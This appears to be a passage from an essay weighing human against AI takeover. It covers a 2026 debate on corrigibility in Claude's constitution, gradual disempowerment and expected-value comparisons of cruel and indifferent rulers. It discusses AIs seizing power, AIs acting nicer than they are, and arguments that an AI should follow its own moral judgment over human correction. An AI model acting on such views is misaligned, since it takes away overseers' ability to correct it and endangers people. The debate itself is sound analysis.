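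AIs also haven't faced the temptations humans face. People describe themselves as nicer than they act, and an AI that had something to gain might do the same. The reader who raised this compared AIs to chain restaurants, which often treat customers better than independent ones do because they have more reputation to lose. That is a reason to expect good behaviour from AI, but only while customers can go elsewhere.

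The longest dispute was about extinction. One participant argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals could easily kill everyone. Another answered that past conquerors needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred. The first thought that even a tyrant wants love or fear from real people, and that imitations wouldn't satisfy him. The other expected AIs to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive company than humans, so an uncaring dictator would have little reason to keep us alive.

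Even if Davidson is right, a government can't choose between the plans on his conclusion alone. He compares humans and AIs that have seized power, whereas the government would appoint the twelve, and it also has to consider how likely each plan is to fail. Suppose that building an AI leads to a takeover 20 per cent of the time, with a loss of 100, and that enhancing humans leads to one 5 per cent of the time, with a loss of 150. The expected loss is 20 for the AI and 7.5 for enhancement, so the government should still prefer enhancement.

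### The exchange over Claude's constitution

In March 2026, a dispute about Anthropic's AI, Claude, became an argument about who should carry human values. Zack M. Davis (2026) argued in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* that the constitution should put more emphasis on Claude accepting correction and less on its independent moral judgment.

He first gives the best case against his own view. If correct morality consisted of 100 yes-or-no points, and each person had a one in ten chance of being wrong on each, the average person would get 90 right and only about one in 38,000 would get all 100. But people make different mistakes, so an AI that has learned from everybody's writing could follow the majority on each point and do better than almost any individual.

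By the same arithmetic, a panel of twelve such people who voted on every point would have a correct majority on all 100 about 95 per cent of the time. Both results hold only if the errors are independent, so a bias that all humans share would remain.

Davis would welcome a moral AI, but he fears developers would specify morality wrongly. He imagines an assistant trained never to write erotica. A superintelligent successor might conclude that human sexuality is immoral and forcibly alter people to remove it. If the AI accepted correction, people could stop it and try again. Davis thinks this corrigibility may be easier to get right than morality, and that it would let people postpone an irreversible decision.

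A commenter asked who would be giving the orders, and expected presidents, generals and rich people to control a corrigible AI. His first choice among possible futures was one in which power is spread fairly equally among humans and AI is under everyone's control. His second was one in which moral AIs win a decent share, and his third was one in which corrigible AIs serve powerful humans. He ranked an accident that kills everyone fourth and astronomical suffering last. Another participant thought corrigible AI would lead to astronomical suffering by default, because power has historically made people sadistic and future technology could make torture much worse and longer. The participant gave the example of Robespierre, the French revolutionary who had opposed the death penalty before the Terror.

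The commenter's favourite future may be hard to maintain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the influence people have through voting and consumer choice, even if no AI suddenly seizes power. Davis made a similar point about elections. He thinks they used to be a rough guide to who would win a civil war, so once people have no military value, their votes count only if whoever holds power cares about them.

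Some participants hoped that powerful people would care enough. Davis pointed out that governments already spend money on people they don't seem to need, including prisoners, and that a comfortable retirement for humanity would cost very little in a world of enormous wealth. The commenter replied that the powerful still need workers and soldiers, and that they may want to dominate people as well as be charitable to them.

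Greater wealth doesn't settle this disagreement. A ruler who gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of his spending on a purpose will divide his wealth in proportion to how much he cares about each purpose, however rich he is. If 0.0001 per cent of his concern is for strangers' happiness and 0.0002 per cent is for dominating them, he will spend twice as much on domination as on kindness. One defender of corrigible AI argued that most people have more empathy than sadism, since more of them give to charity than spit on the homeless for fun. An opponent answered that people who reach power may not be like most people, and that people in other times burned cats for entertainment.

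Dai thought the commenter put too much emphasis on corruption. He saw a larger set of connected human problems, including poor strategic judgment and moral dynamics that are alarming even in normal circumstances. These made him unsure how to rank the three futures the commenter preferred to extinction. He thought a future run by powerful humans with corrigible AIs might be somewhat more rational than one where everyone has power, and less likely to go collectively mad when AIs manipulate people. A smaller group would also find it easier to coordinate to avoid a destructive race.

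The commenter still preferred moral AI to corrigible AI. He thought the technical risks were about equal, but that human masters would drift or become corrupt, while a moral AI would try to protect people from this. Dai answered that a moral AI would also have to be good at philosophy, which seems hard. There is fairly strong evidence that at least some humans and groups can make philosophical progress, and Dai had some hope that a corrigible AI would preserve this ability.

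That supports the twelve as moral judges more than as rulers, because philosophical progress has mostly come from people who could argue with one another but could not impose their conclusions. The commenter also doubted that a corrigible AI would keep its users sane. A person could use it to gradually change both herself and the AI until both had gone badly wrong. To prevent this, the AI would need to know what manipulation is and which changes are harmful, and that is much of what a moral AI needs to know. A moral AI could also leave some philosophical questions to humans.

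*A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* suggests that a philosophically competent AI would have moral uncertainty of its own and would want to keep its options open rather than blindly serve human interests. Its author felt unfortunate to belong to a species with very low strategic and philosophical competence, and wondered how an AI might feel about having to obey that species. A commenter replied that the argument may depend on seeing AIs as agents in their own right. If that view is wrong, people could perhaps use an AI's philosophical abilities without giving it aims of its own.

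### Indifference and cruelty

Much of the disagreement about carriers is over which kind of failure is worse. An indifferent carrier, like the paperclip AI, kills people because they are in its way or because it wants their atoms. A cruel one wants people to suffer, so it has a reason to keep them alive.

To compare the two, let a lifeless universe have a value of 0, the best possible future a value of 1 and the worst a value of −*k*. If a carrier has a chance *g* of producing the best future and a chance *c* of producing the worst, and otherwise leaves nothing of value, its expected value is

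*g* − *k* × *c*.

Suppose a human who seizes power has a 50 per cent chance of producing the best future and a 5 per cent chance of producing the worst, while an AI's chances are 10 and 1 per cent. The human is the better carrier if *k* is below 10, and the AI is better if *k* is above 10. Two people can therefore accept all of Davidson's claims about how humans and AIs behave and still disagree about which takeover to fear more. If imitating human cruelty raised the AI's chance of producing the worst future to 3 per cent, the human would be better for any *k* below 20.

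One critic of genetic enhancement considers everyone's death almost infinitely better than the worst futures. He would want every enhanced child to have far more empathy and far less sadism than ordinary people. With *k* that large, the carrier with the smaller chance of cruelty is the better choice, however little good it might do. But this view implies that a lifeless universe is better than almost any future with people in it, because nearly all such futures carry some risk of extreme suffering. The strict negative utilitarians described earlier might accept this, but most other people would probably take it as evidence that *k* is finite.

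Indifference can also cause suffering. Hardly anyone farms chickens to hurt them, yet billions live in bad conditions because people want cheap meat. One participant in the 2026 discussion made this comparison when someone brought up the burning of cats. An indifferent AI might likewise run vast numbers of suffering minds if they did useful work, and the result could be much worse than an empty universe.

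A human tyranny may also leave a chance of recovery, which extinction does not. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it will last a hundred years on average, and the survivors might then build something better over the next million years. This favours a human carrier, even a cruel one, provided the regime can collapse. If the tyrant has a corrigible AI that goes on enforcing his orders after his death, there may be no chance of recovery.
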